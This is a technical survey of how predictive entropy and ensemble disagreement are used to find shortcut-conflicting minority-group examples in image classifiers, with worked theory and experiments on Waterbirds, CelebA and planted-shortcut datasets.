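# Using predictive entropy to find minority-group examples in classifiers trained on biased data

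## Shortcuts, minority groups and predictive entropy

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Training adjusts a neural network's weights until its answers match the labels on a set of example pictures, but it does not specify which features of a picture the network should rely on. If nearly every photograph of a waterbird shows water, water predicts the label almost as well as the bird does. Researchers call a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general a shortcut or a spurious feature. The bird's bill and feet are core features, which define the class and still predict the label when the background does not.

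Classifiers also learn shortcuts outside bird photographs. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, collect cases from earlier work, including a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture and a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that relied on hospital-specific markers, which correlated with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. They also complain that the subject has too many names. Papers on "shortcut learning", "simplicity bias" and "the Clever Hans effect" deal with much the same failure and seldom cite one another.

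Predictive entropy measures how uncertain a classifier, or a set of classifiers, is about an input. Between 2021 and 2023, several research groups tried to use it to find the few examples in a biased data set whose shortcut points to the wrong label, when nobody has marked those examples beforehand. They reasoned that if a picture shows a bird against a background that suggests the wrong label, the bird and background pull the prediction in opposite directions, so the probabilities should be close to even. The idea is still in use; for example, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses a model's uncertainty both to detect a shortcut and to correct for it.

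### Waterbirds and CelebA

Much of the evidence comes from one artificial data set, Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of an existing photograph collection and pasting them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all other birds "landbird", and put 95% of each class in the training set on its matching background. The training set has 4,795 images, and Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, gives the count for each combination of class and background.

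| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Each cell of the table is a group. The 4,555 images in which background and bird match are aligned examples, because using the shortcut gives the true label. The other 240 images, 5% of the data, are conflicting examples. They form the two minority groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

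CelebA is a dataset of celebrity photographs with 162,770 training images. The task is to classify hair as blond or dark, and the shortcut is gender, because most blond people in the data are women. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 images.

### Why the average hides the failure

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, adjusts a network's weights to reduce the average loss over the training examples. The usual loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. On Waterbirds, a rule that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly and get all 240 conflicting images wrong, so almost all the pressure to learn anything about birds comes from those 240.

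Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on both data sets and measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst. The network scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group on Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA. The average can stay high despite such a gap because it weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the Waterbirds training data, so a 40% error rate on them lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

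The same Waterbirds network classified all of its training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It had fitted the minority images without learning anything from them that carried over to new ones. Kumar's explanation is that the network classifies the aligned examples using a rule shared across a large part of the data, and memorises the rest one at a time. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after a single pass through the data, the network got only 7.1% of its worst group's training images right, and 6.7% at test. Because there may be no training errors left by the end of training, a method that looks for them has to look early or keep the network from fitting everything.

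If every training image carried a group label, one could train the classifier to minimise the loss on the worst group, a procedure known as group distributionally robust optimisation. In a tuned comparison, Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 91.4% this way. But someone has to supply the labels, and for a classifier of toxic comments, where the shortcut is the mention of a demographic group, annotators would have to record every identity that every comment mentions. Labelling also requires knowing what the shortcut is, and often nobody does. Delzer and Bender tried to automate the job with a tool that clusters heat maps of the image regions a network relied on, but found that it worked poorly for very small minority groups, where it is most needed.

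Researchers therefore look directly for the examples that conflict with the shortcut. With even an imperfect list, they can give those examples more weight in a second round of training or have a person inspect them.

### Flagging by loss

The older way to draw up such a list uses the loss. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) tracked the training loss separately for aligned and conflicting examples (they call these "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting"). The loss on aligned examples quickly fell to nearly zero. The loss on conflicting examples rose at first and began to fall only after that. This pattern depended on the shortcut being easier to learn than the core feature. With coloured digits, a network trained to read the digit relied on the colour, but a network trained to name the colour was not misled by the digit.

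Their method trains two networks side by side. The first uses a modified loss that favours examples the network already gets right, which exaggerates its reliance on the shortcut. The second network then trains with a weight on each example,

$$W(x) = \frac{L_B(x,y)}{L_B(x,y) + L_D(x,y)},$$

where $L_B$ is the loss of the deliberately biased network and $L_D$ the loss of the second one. An example that the biased network finds hard and the second finds easy gets a weight near one.

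*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler method. It trains an ordinary network for a limited number of passes, collects the training examples that network misclassifies, and trains a fresh network on data that repeats those examples many times. The first network, usually called the identification model, is used only to find these examples. Both methods raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, though *Just Train Twice* still needed group labels on a small validation set to decide, among other things, when to stop training the identification model.

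Loss and error depend on both the prediction and the label, whereas entropy depends only on the prediction. If a network gives a waterbird on land a 0.99 probability of being a landbird, the loss is $-\log_2 0.01$, about 6.6 bits, which puts the image at the top of a ranking by loss. The loss is the same when the network gives 0.99 to landbird for an ordinary landbird in a forest that an annotator has mislabeled "waterbird". The loss therefore doesn't distinguish a useful example from a labeling error, and a method that gives high-loss images more weight will train harder on both.

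Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022) made this their main argument for entropy in *Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*. They want to find the conflicting examples, which they call "spurious-cue-free", without including the mislabelled ones. Entropy does leave out the mislabelled landbird, since a prediction of 0.99 counts as nearly certain whatever the annotator wrote, but it leaves out the waterbird on land for the same reason. Entropy helps only if the network's probabilities on the conflicting image are somewhere near 0.5, which is an assumption about what the network has learned. Entropy is also not wholly independent of the labels, because the network was trained on them. Oh and colleagues warn that the entropy of mislabelled images can rise as the network starts to memorise them.

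A second practical difference is that predictive entropy, unlike loss, can be calculated without labels, so it can score unlabelled pictures.

### Entropy, ensembles and sampled networks

For class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ the entropy is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k .$$

With two classes, predictive entropy ranges from 0 bits, when one class has all the probability, to 1 bit, when each has half. With $K$ classes, the maximum is $\log_2 K$ bits.

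Predictive entropy can be computed from a single network, but single networks tend to put too much probability on one class, so most of the work considered here averages several. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed the most common arrangement, the deep ensemble, as an alternative that takes less computation than Bayesian methods. The method trains several copies of a network, five by default, and averages their predicted probabilities. Each copy starts from different random weights and sees the whole training set in a different random order. Giving each copy a different random resample of the data, as is standard with other kinds of ensemble, made the results worse. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues wanted uncertainty to rise on images from a different data set. A waterbird in a forest is a subtler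 case, because the training set contains many waterbirds and many forests but few examples of the two together.

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights where an ordinary network has a single setting. One starts with a prior distribution, and the training data turn it into a posterior, in which weights that explain the data well have high probability. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of useful size, so in practice one draws samples from it. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics is a way of drawing them with little more than the ordinary training loop. Let $U(w)$ be the total loss on the training data for weights $w$, minus the logarithm of the prior. The posterior is then proportional to $e^{-U(w)}$, and each step of the procedure replaces the old weights with

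$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\, g + z\sqrt{2\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $g$ is the gradient of $U$ at the old weights, estimated from a small batch of data, and $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise. As *Low-Precision Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2022) points out, the noise is the only departure from ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Without it the weights would settle at a point. With it they keep wandering, and in 2011 Welling and Teh, in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, showed that if the step size shrinks gradually the successive weights become samples from the true posterior.

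Oh and colleagues use this procedure for their identification model. They save a snapshot of the weights at regular intervals and average the snapshots' outputs. As written, their formula averages the raw outputs before converting them to probabilities, so the decomposition below does not apply exactly to their score. The snapshots also come from a single training run, whereas the members of a deep ensemble are each trained from scratch.

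### Three cases with two members

Suppose an ensemble has $M$ members, and member $m$ gives the class probabilities $p^{(m)}$. Write $\bar p$ for their average. Predictive entropy, or total uncertainty, is the entropy of the average, and it splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\big(p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}} .$$

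Expected entropy measures how uncertain the members' individual predictions are on average. Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the expected entropy, and it measures how much the members' predictions differ. It equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, from each member's prediction to the average prediction. It is zero exactly when all members give the same probabilities.

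The table shows how the parts behave in an example with two members and two classes. It gives each member's probability of "waterbird" for a picture of a waterbird on land, and the entropies in bits.

| Members' predictions | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
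| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

If one member had learned to look at the bird and the other at the background, we would expect predictions like 0.99 and 0.01. Each member is nearly certain, so almost all of the uncertainty comes from their disagreement. If both members used both features and the features cancelled out, both would predict 0.5. The total uncertainty would still be 1 bit, but ranking by mutual information would put this picture at the bottom because the members agree. Flagging examples by disagreement alone therefore assumes that the members have learned different features.

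If both members give the correct class a probability of 0.99, the picture goes unflagged, which does little harm because they are right. But if both have learned the background and give the correct class a probability of 0.01, predictive entropy is the same 0.08 bits, even though the whole ensemble is wrong. Adding members would not help if they also learned the background, and they might well do so, since they train on the same data and differ only in their starting weights and the order of the training examples. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann, 2025) notes that shortcuts can make ensemble members disagree, but that all members can also learn the same shortcut.

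Many papers call expected entropy "aleatoric" uncertainty, meaning noise in the data that no amount of training would remove, and mutual information "epistemic" uncertainty, meaning lack of knowledge. These labels are convenient but open to dispute. Wimmer and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias is unknown. When every possible bias is equally plausible, arguably the state of greatest ignorance, mutual information is only about 0.28 bits. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when one is sure that the coin always lands the same way up but cannot tell which way. Andreas (2021), in a working note, makes the related objection that if the members of an ensemble get better at giving even probabilities to unfamiliar inputs, their disagreement on those inputs falls, even though the ensemble has no more information about them than before. It seems safer to read mutual information as disagreement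 and to argue separately for any further interpretation.

### Precision, recall and lift

The method ranks examples by predictive entropy and flags those above a chosen cut-off. Precision is the share of flagged examples that belong to a minority group. Recall is the share of minority examples that the method flags. Lift is precision divided by the minority's share of the data set, so flagging at random has an expected lift of 1.

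Kumar provides a worked example that uses a signal other than entropy. The method blurs each training image and flags it if the network's predicted class changes. In a single training run on Waterbirds, it flagged 462 images, of which 169 were conflicting, for a precision of 36.6%. There were 240 conflicting images in total, so recall was 70.4%. The minority groups make up 5% of the data, so the lift (precision divided by that share) is about 7.3.

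None of these figures means much alone. Flagging all 4,795 images would give perfect recall but a lift of 1. Flagging just one image, correctly, would give perfect precision and the highest lift possible on this data set, about 20, but a recall below half a percent. The maximum lift also depends on how the minority is defined. Liu and colleagues call lift "enrichment" and compute it separately for each group. For waterbirds on land, the base rate is then 1.2% and the maximum lift about 86, so their figures aren't directly comparable with a lift computed over both minority groups.

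Which measure matters more depends on how the list is used. Kumar argues that in retraining a false alarm does little harm, since it only gives some extra weight to an aligned image, while a missed minority image stays hidden. If a person has to examine each flagged picture, as in medical imaging, every false alarm takes that person's time, and a precision of 36.6% means looking at nearly three pictures for each minority image found.

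## Theory: when conflicting cues raise entropy

Whether predictive entropy ranks conflicting examples near the top depends on how the classifier weighs the core feature against the shortcut. The simplest model for working this out has one of each. Let $c$ be $+1$ if the bird looks like a waterbird and $-1$ if it looks like a landbird, and let $a$ be $+1$ for a water background and $-1$ for land. A logistic classifier adds the two cues with weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ and turns the resulting score into a probability:

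$$s = w_c\,c + w_s\,a, \qquad P(\text{waterbird}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}} .$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 and an entropy of 1 bit. Entropy depends only on the score's absolute value and falls as that value grows. If both weights are positive, the absolute value is $w_s + w_c$ on aligned examples, where the cues have the same sign, and $|w_s - w_c|$ on conflicting examples. Conflicting examples therefore have higher entropy, and the two absolute values differ by twice the smaller weight.

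| Shortcut weight | Core weight | Entropy, aligned (bits) | Entropy, conflicting (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.027 |

With weights of 2 and 1, the score has size 3 for an aligned picture and 1 for a conflicting one, and entropy separates the two easily. With weights of 6 and 0.1, the classifier relies almost completely on the background. The sizes are then 6.1 and 5.9, and the conflicting picture's entropy is higher by only 0.004 bits. Blur, cropping or chance in training would change a picture's entropy by more than that, so in practice the gap would disappear. The loss still separates the two pictures easily, because the classifier gives the conflicting picture's true class a probability of about 0.3%. That is a loss of 8.5 bits, compared with 0.003 bits for the aligned picture.

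The entropy signal is strongest when the classifier gives the conflicting cues equal weight, so that they cancel. It weakens as the classifier comes to rely entirely on the shortcut, which is when the minority group most needs help.

Even in the favourable case, the ranking depends on every picture showing its cues equally clearly. Suppose a picture of a distant landbird in fog shows two cues that agree, both at 30% of their usual strength. With weights of 2 and 1, its score has size 0.9 and its entropy is 0.87 bits, slightly more than that of a sharp picture whose cues conflict.

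### How training sets the weights

The weights come out of training, and some recent theory describes how. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analyse a very wide network made of two separate parts, one that receives only the core feature and one that receives only the shortcut. Let $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ be the strengths of the two features and $\alpha$ the share of aligned examples. Averaged over random starting weights, the score in favour of the true label starts at zero and first changes at the rate

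$$\frac{\beta_c}{2} \pm \frac{\beta_s(2\alpha-1)}{2},$$

with a plus for aligned examples and a minus for conflicting ones. This is the two-cue model again, with weights that grow over time. On Waterbirds $\alpha$ is 0.95, so the correlation discounts the shortcut's strength by only a tenth. If the shortcut term is the larger one, the network begins by learning the conflicting examples wrongly, and their loss climbs above that of a coin flip while the loss on aligned examples falls. Nam and colleagues had observed this early rise in practice.

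Fazla and Hashemi conclude that any score that increases with the loss will mostly reflect the shortcut. This is a defect for their purpose, which is to measure how hard the bird itself is to recognise, but it would help someone looking for minority images. The result doesn't apply to entropy, however, because entropy ignores the sign of the classifier's score and is therefore as low for a confident mistake as for an equally confident correct prediction.

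Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, reach a similar result for a two-layer network trained with squared error. If the majority groups are much larger than the minority groups and the noise is modest, the network's output separates majority from minority groups within each class early in training. Again, this separation uses the signed output together with the label.

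Their formulas also cover classes of unequal size. Early in training, the bird's contribution to the output is proportional to the number of training pictures in its class, and the background's contribution is proportional to the number of waterbirds on that background minus the number of landbirds on it. The table applies this to the Waterbirds counts, treating bird and background as equally strong and omitting noise and constant terms. Positive numbers favour "waterbird", and only their relative sizes matter.

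| Group | From the bird | From the background | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | −0.77 | −0.72 | −1.49 |
| Landbird on water | −0.77 | +0.18 | −0.59 |
| Waterbird on land | +0.23 | −0.72 | −0.49 |
| Waterbird on water | +0.23 | +0.18 | +0.41 |

Waterbirds on water, an aligned group of 1,057 pictures, have the score nearest zero and so the highest entropy. The two conflicting groups come next, with 240 pictures between them. The two-cue model did not predict this because it treats the classes symmetrically, whereas 77% of the Waterbirds training pictures show landbirds. If the background is twice as strong as the bird, the score for waterbirds on land moves to −1.20, and the network misclassifies them with more certainty than it has about waterbirds on water or landbirds on water. These results come from a simplified model of the first stage of training, and a network that starts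 from pretrained features or gives the rarer class more weight could behave differently. Still, they suggest that entropy may partly pick out the rarer class.

Theoretical and experimental results differ on what happens later. Yang and colleagues prove that if the shortcut is much less noisy than the core feature, the network soon classifies the majority of examples almost entirely by the shortcut. With balanced classes and a shortcut ten times less noisy, the core feature's contribution on those examples is at most about 0.14, against a training target of 1. That is close to the case with weights of 6 and 0.1. *Complexity Matters* (2024), a study of networks trained on artificial true-or-false features, finds that when the correlation is strong, the weights on the shortcut remain sizeable even after the network has learned the core feature confidently. Both weights can therefore stay positive,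 which is more encouraging for the use of entropy.

A classifier can also memorise minority training examples, and *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces this memorisation to a small set of neurons. In the two-cue model, memorising a picture adds a third term to its score, specific to that picture. As this term grows, the score of a conflicting picture moves from the wrong side of zero to the right side. Its entropy rises to 1 bit as the score reaches zero and then falls, so the same picture can rank high or low depending on when one measures it.

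### Two theorems about entropy and loss

Oh and colleagues give a formal argument for preferring entropy to loss when some labels are wrong. In their data model, the true label $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each of $d$ features is also $+1$ or $-1$. Feature $i$ is $+1$ with probability $p_i$ in the positive class and $p'_i$ in the negative class, and the features are independent within each class. Each recorded label is wrong with probability $\eta$.

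Their example is a data set of cows and camels in which 98% of the cows but only 5% of the camels stand on green pasture. To measure how well a cow's features fit its class, they define a "spurious cue score",

$$\Psi(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} s_i\,x_i ,$$

where $s_i$ has the same sign as $p_i - p'_i$ and can simply equal it. The background contributes $0.98 - 0.05 = 0.93$ to the score of a cow on pasture and $-0.93$ to that of a cow in the desert. For camels the signs are reversed. A low score means that the features, taken together, fit the animal's true class poorly.

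Oh and colleagues fit a linear regression to the recorded labels over the whole distribution, so the classifier has no finite training set to memorise. They compute entropy by passing its output through the logistic function, and flag the examples with the highest entropy. They prove (Theorem 1) that for any tolerance $\epsilon$ below 0.5, if the flagged share of the data is small enough and there are enough features, at least $1-\epsilon$ of the flagged examples have spurious cue scores in the lowest fraction $\epsilon$ of their true class. This holds at every noise rate $\eta$ below 50%.

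Theorem 2 concerns the share $\theta$ of the data with the largest errors. Among these, the proportion with wrong labels is at least

$$\min\!\left(1, \frac{\eta}{\theta}\right) - \frac{C}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $C$ depends on the noise rate and the tolerance but not on the number of features. With 10% of labels wrong and very many features, the top 5% by loss would be almost all mislabelled, and at least half of the top 20% would be.

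### How the proof works

The regression weights have an exact formula:

$$\beta_i = k\,(1-2\eta)\,\frac{p_i - p'_i}{v_i},$$

where $v_i$ is the variance of feature $i$ within a class, averaged over the two classes, and $k$ is a positive constant shared by all features. Label noise enters only through the factor $1-2\eta$, and the intercept shrinks by the same factor. At 30% noise, every output is 0.4 times what it would have been with clean labels. All the entropies rise, but their order doesn't change.

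Outputs for cows are positive on average, and each one is rarely far from that average because it sums many independent features. The proportion of cows with a negative output shrinks exponentially as the number of features grows. Since hardly any cows have negative outputs, the cows with outputs closest to zero, and therefore the highest entropy, are those with the lowest outputs.

The last step is to connect a low output to a low spurious cue score. Both are weighted sums of the same features, and each feature's two weights have the same sign, so the sums are positively correlated. With many features, their joint distribution is close to a two-dimensional normal distribution, so a cow with an extremely low output is very likely to have a low spurious cue score. Theorem 2 also requires that outputs almost never fall on the wrong side of zero. If the regression almost never disagrees with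 the true label, it can disagree with the recorded label only when the recorded label is wrong.

The proof is not designed to give a practical cut-off. For a tolerance of 0.1, its formula puts the entropy threshold more than 300 standard deviations out in the tail of a normal distribution, where no real data set has any examples. A sharper proof could probably give a much less extreme threshold. Theorem 1 establishes the direction of the relationship but gives no usable estimate of precision or recall.

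*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) models the majority's and minority's scores as two normal distributions and derives conditions under which minority examples outnumber majority examples in one tail. These conditions depend on the variances and require that the minority not be too rare. For example, with equal variances and a 5% minority, the region where minority examples outnumber the rest contains under 1% of the minority if the two averages are one standard deviation apart, and about 70% if they are three apart. Because the scores are signed, the result applies to entropy only when the minority's tail is the one nearer zero.

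### Where the theorems part from a failing classifier

Theorem 1 is hard to apply to shortcuts because its classifier gets almost every true label right, including those of cows in the desert, so nobody would need to search for a minority group. By contrast, the standard network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds got 40% of its worst group wrong. Once conflicting examples lie on the wrong side of zero, the lowest output no longer implies the highest entropy. In the two-cue model with weights of 6 and 0.1, a conflicting picture's score for its true label is −5.9. This is the lowest score in its class, but the picture has very little entropy because the model confidently predicts the wrong label.

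The same criticism applies to Theorem 2. Loss isolates mislabelled examples there because the model makes hardly any other mistakes. If a classifier misclassified minority examples, the high-loss set would include those as well as mislabelled ones. The mix would depend on the noise rate and the size of the minority group, and the theorem doesn't show how to predict it.

The assumption that features are independent within a class is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a minority group. If the background is one feature among thousands, none of which has much influence on the output, then a cow that is typical in everything but its background will not be among the most uncertain examples. Oh and colleagues remark that in practice many features can reflect one background. But then the sand, the bright sky and the missing grass occur together, so the features are not independent within the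 class and the theorem does not apply.

The regression cannot be overconfident either. It is fitted to targets of $+1$ and $-1$, and with many features its outputs cluster around $1-2\eta$ and $-(1-2\eta)$. With clean labels, a typical example therefore has an output near $\pm 1$ and an entropy of about 0.84 bits. The model has no equivalent of a score of 6. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks can be overconfident, and they design their identification model to limit this.

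Despite its name, the spurious cue score sums over every feature that predicts the label, including core features. Suppose that, besides the background, a cow has ten body features, each present in 90% of cows and 10% of camels. Each then contributes 0.8 to the score if visible and −0.8 if not. A cow in the desert with all ten visible scores $8 - 0.93 = 7.07$. A cow on pasture with two of them hidden behind a fence scores $6.4 - 1.6 + 0.93 = 5.73$, which is lower even though its background predicts the correct label. A low score means that an example is atypical of its class, either because it breaks the shortcut or for another reason, such as hidden body features.

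The protection against label noise comes mostly from the data model's assumption that labels flip at random, regardless of what the picture shows. Under that assumption, any rule that uses only the picture will flag mislabelled examples at the base rate $\eta$, as random selection would. Human annotators presumably make more mistakes on unclear pictures, so high-entropy pictures would have a higher rate of wrong labels than the dataset as a whole.

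### Disagreement between ensemble members

These theorems concern the entropy of a single model. Oh and colleagues leave splitting predictive entropy into expected entropy and mutual information to future work, but suggest that dropping the expected entropy, which comes from noise in the data, might improve their method. That would mean ranking examples by how much ensemble members disagree, so it matters whether shortcuts cause disagreement.

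Wimmer and colleagues argue that ensemble members will disagree unless they all settle on the same shortcut. Only one mapping from features to labels is correct, so when members conflict, at most one can have learned it and the others must be following spurious patterns. The researchers tested this by showing small ensembles digits from a class absent from training, so the test did not cover familiar digits with conflicting cues.

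A result about linear models shows more exactly when members disagree. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, considers an ensemble of linear regressions with more weights than training examples, each trained until it fits the data exactly. If the starting weights are random with standard deviation $\sigma_0$, the variance of the members' predictions at an input $x$ is

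$$\sigma_0^2\,\lVert P x\rVert^2 ,$$

where $Px$ is the part of $x$ that no weighted combination of training inputs can reproduce. Training corrects the weights only in directions that the training inputs cover. In all other directions each member keeps its random starting weights, and these differ. In simulations, ensembles of 256 members matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

Young's formula applies to the two cues, although Young does not study shortcuts. Each picture can be represented by a pair of numbers, with the bird first and the background second. If the cues always agree in training, every training input is $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$. The conflicting input $(1,-1)$ is perpendicular to these, so the members' predictions for it have variance $2\sigma_0^2$, while their predictions for aligned inputs are identical. This is the desired behaviour, but adding a single conflicting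 example with its correct label removes the variance, because the training inputs then cover both directions and every member puts all its weight on the bird.

With more features, one conflicting example no longer makes the ensemble members agree on every input, but members that fit the training data exactly still agree on every training input. In this linear setting, disagreement after full training can therefore reveal conflicts in new pictures but not in the training set, which is what one has to search before retraining. Real deep ensembles are not linear, and people often stop training them early, so some disagreement on the training set may remain.

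Young also considers the case in which training leads every member to the same best predictor. Disagreement then vanishes, even if that predictor's predictions remain uncertain. In an experiment with eight small networks, mutual information fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats at the end, while the correct value stayed at 0.368 nats throughout. Disagreement would also vanish if every member learned the same shortcut.

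### Entropy does not show which cue is the shortcut

In the two-cue model, a classifier with a shortcut weight of 2 and a core weight of 1 gives a conflicting picture a 73% probability of belonging to the wrong class. If the weights are exchanged, it gives 73% to the right class. The entropy is 0.84 bits in both cases. Exchanging the weights leaves the entropy of every other input unchanged too, because the formula for the size of the score treats the two cues identically. High entropy can therefore indicate that two cues conflict, but not which of them defines the class.

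One might expect the labels to settle the question, and they do if the core feature always matches the label. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show that otherwise they may not. In their example, two features each take two values. The first matches the label in 75% of the data and the second in 85%, and whether one matches is independent of whether the other does. The data come from two sources in equal parts, but nobody has recorded which example came from which. Two accounts fit the pooled data equally well:

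| | First feature matches the label | Second feature matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| The first is core | 75% in both sources | 80% in one source, 90% in the other |
| The second is core | 80% in one source, 70% in the other | 85% in both sources |

The core feature is the one whose relation to the label stays the same across sources. The pooled data are the same whichever of the two features is core, so any classifier trained on them, and its entropy, would also be the same. The best possible classifier would have an entropy of 0.31 bits when the features agree and 0.93 bits when they disagree. Flagging the uncertain inputs would therefore pick out exactly the 32.5% of the data where the features disagree. The shortcut points to the wrong label in 35% of these flagged examples if the first feature is core and in 65% if the second is, so the data do not determine the precision of the flagged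 set.

Lin and colleagues also proved a general version and tested the example on coloured digits, once with shape as the core feature and once with colour. *Learning from Failure*, the loss-based method described earlier, reached 21.2% test accuracy when shape was core and 74.2% when colour was. A method that tries to infer the sources from the data reached 67.2% and 17.8%, respectively. Each method in effect had a built-in assumption about which feature was the shortcut. Only a method that was given each example's source did reasonably well in both cases, with 66.4% and 84.7%.

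Later work agrees that the missing information has to come from elsewhere. *FiLoRA* (2026) finds that in a collection of emotional speech videos, surface features of the image are about as strongly associated with the label as the speakers' expressions are, so strength of association does not identify the core feature. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that even when the sources of the data are known, recovering the core features is statistically impossible if the sources do not differ enough in how the shortcut relates to the label. Lin and colleagues suggest using side information, such as the time or place at which each example was recorded. Without side information, a method has to assume something about the shortcut, most often that a network learns it first.

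## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Researchers can't check whether uncertainty finds the examples that conflict with a shortcut until they know which examples those are, and in real-world data someone has to identify them. Several research groups avoided this problem by adding the shortcut to the data themselves, so they knew every conflicting example and could change the shortcut without changing the rest of the data.

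### Colour as a clue to the class

In *Epistemic Uncertainty-Weighted Loss for Visual Bias Mitigation*, Stone, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022) planted a colour shortcut in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They turned 95% of the images in five classes and 5% of the images in the other five grey, so knowing whether an image is grey narrows its likely classes from ten to five. Conflicting images, which make up 5% of the data, are coloured images from the mostly grey classes and grey images from the mostly coloured classes.

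The model was a ResNet-18, a common image network, with weights sampled by a variant of Langevin dynamics. The variant alternates between large steps, which move the weights to a new region, and small steps, during which it collects samples. For each image the researchers measured how much the probability of a class varied from one sample to the next. Up to a constant factor, this is the standard deviation of that probability, so it measures disagreement and not predictive entropy. With two classes and a small standard deviation $\sigma$ around an average probability $\bar p$, mutual information is approximately

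$$I \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2\ln 2\;\bar p\,(1-\bar p)} .$$

A large spread implies high predictive entropy, because probabilities can vary widely only if their average is well away from 0 and 1. High entropy does not imply a large spread, since samples that all predict 0.5 have high entropy but no spread. Ranking the same images by predictive entropy could therefore have worked better or worse than ranking them by spread.

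Images that conflict with the shortcut made up 5% of the data, but 20% of the most uncertain tenth and under 2% of the least uncertain tenth. Out of every 1,000 images, 50 conflict with the shortcut, and 20 of those are among the 100 most uncertain. Flagging these 100 images therefore gives a precision of 20%, a recall of 40% and a lift of 4. A perfect ranking would put all 50 in the top 100, for a lift of 10. Fewer than 2 are among the 100 least uncertain, so at least 28, more than half, are in the 800 between.

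Kumar's blur test, described earlier, flagged almost the same share of Waterbirds, where the minority is also 5% of the data, and found 70% of the minority examples. The data sets and networks differ, so the comparison can't show which method is better, but a method without group labels can clearly reach a recall above 40%.

The network in this experiment had also learned a good deal about the objects. Stone and colleagues tested it on an all-grey and an all-colour version of the test images, and with ordinary training the sampled network averaged 88.1%. Half of the images across the two versions conflict with the shortcut. Even if every mistake fell on a conflicting image, the network would still have classified 76% of those images correctly, whereas a network that used only colour would have scored about 10% overall. In the two-cue model, this corresponds to core and shortcut weights that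 are both large enough to matter, with the core weight usually larger, and theory predicts a useful signal in that case. A lift of 4 here is therefore weak evidence about a classifier that gets most of its minority images wrong.

The top tenth contained four aligned images for every conflicting one. A second experiment in the same paper suggests what such images may look like. The researchers trained a model of the same kind to tell faces from other objects. The faces with the lowest uncertainty were mostly well lit, facing forward, lighter-skinned and unobstructed. Those with the highest uncertainty varied more in lighting, pose and colouring, and were often partly covered. Some of these people may well belong to groups on which the model would perform poorly, but a hat or a shadow could give any face high uncertainty.

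### Four shortcuts behind the same two letters

A result for a colour shortcut may not hold for other shortcuts. Stone, Ravikumar and colleagues (2023) compared four shortcuts in *Implicit Visual Bias Mitigation by Posterior Estimate Sharpening*. They generated 20,000 training images of the letters "s" and "t" in many fonts, each letter filled with a patch of a natural scene and set against a two-colour gradient. In each version of the data, one shortcut feature appeared in 95% of the images of "s" and 5% of those of "t". They trained AlexNet, an older image network, on each version, sampled its weights and scaled the resulting uncertainties to run from 0 to 1.

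| Planted shortcut | Rise in mean uncertainty, conflicting over aligned |
|---|---|
| Texture inside the letter | 0.15 |
| Small square in a random corner | 0.16 |
| Resolution of the whole image | 0.09 |
| Greyscale | 0.20 |

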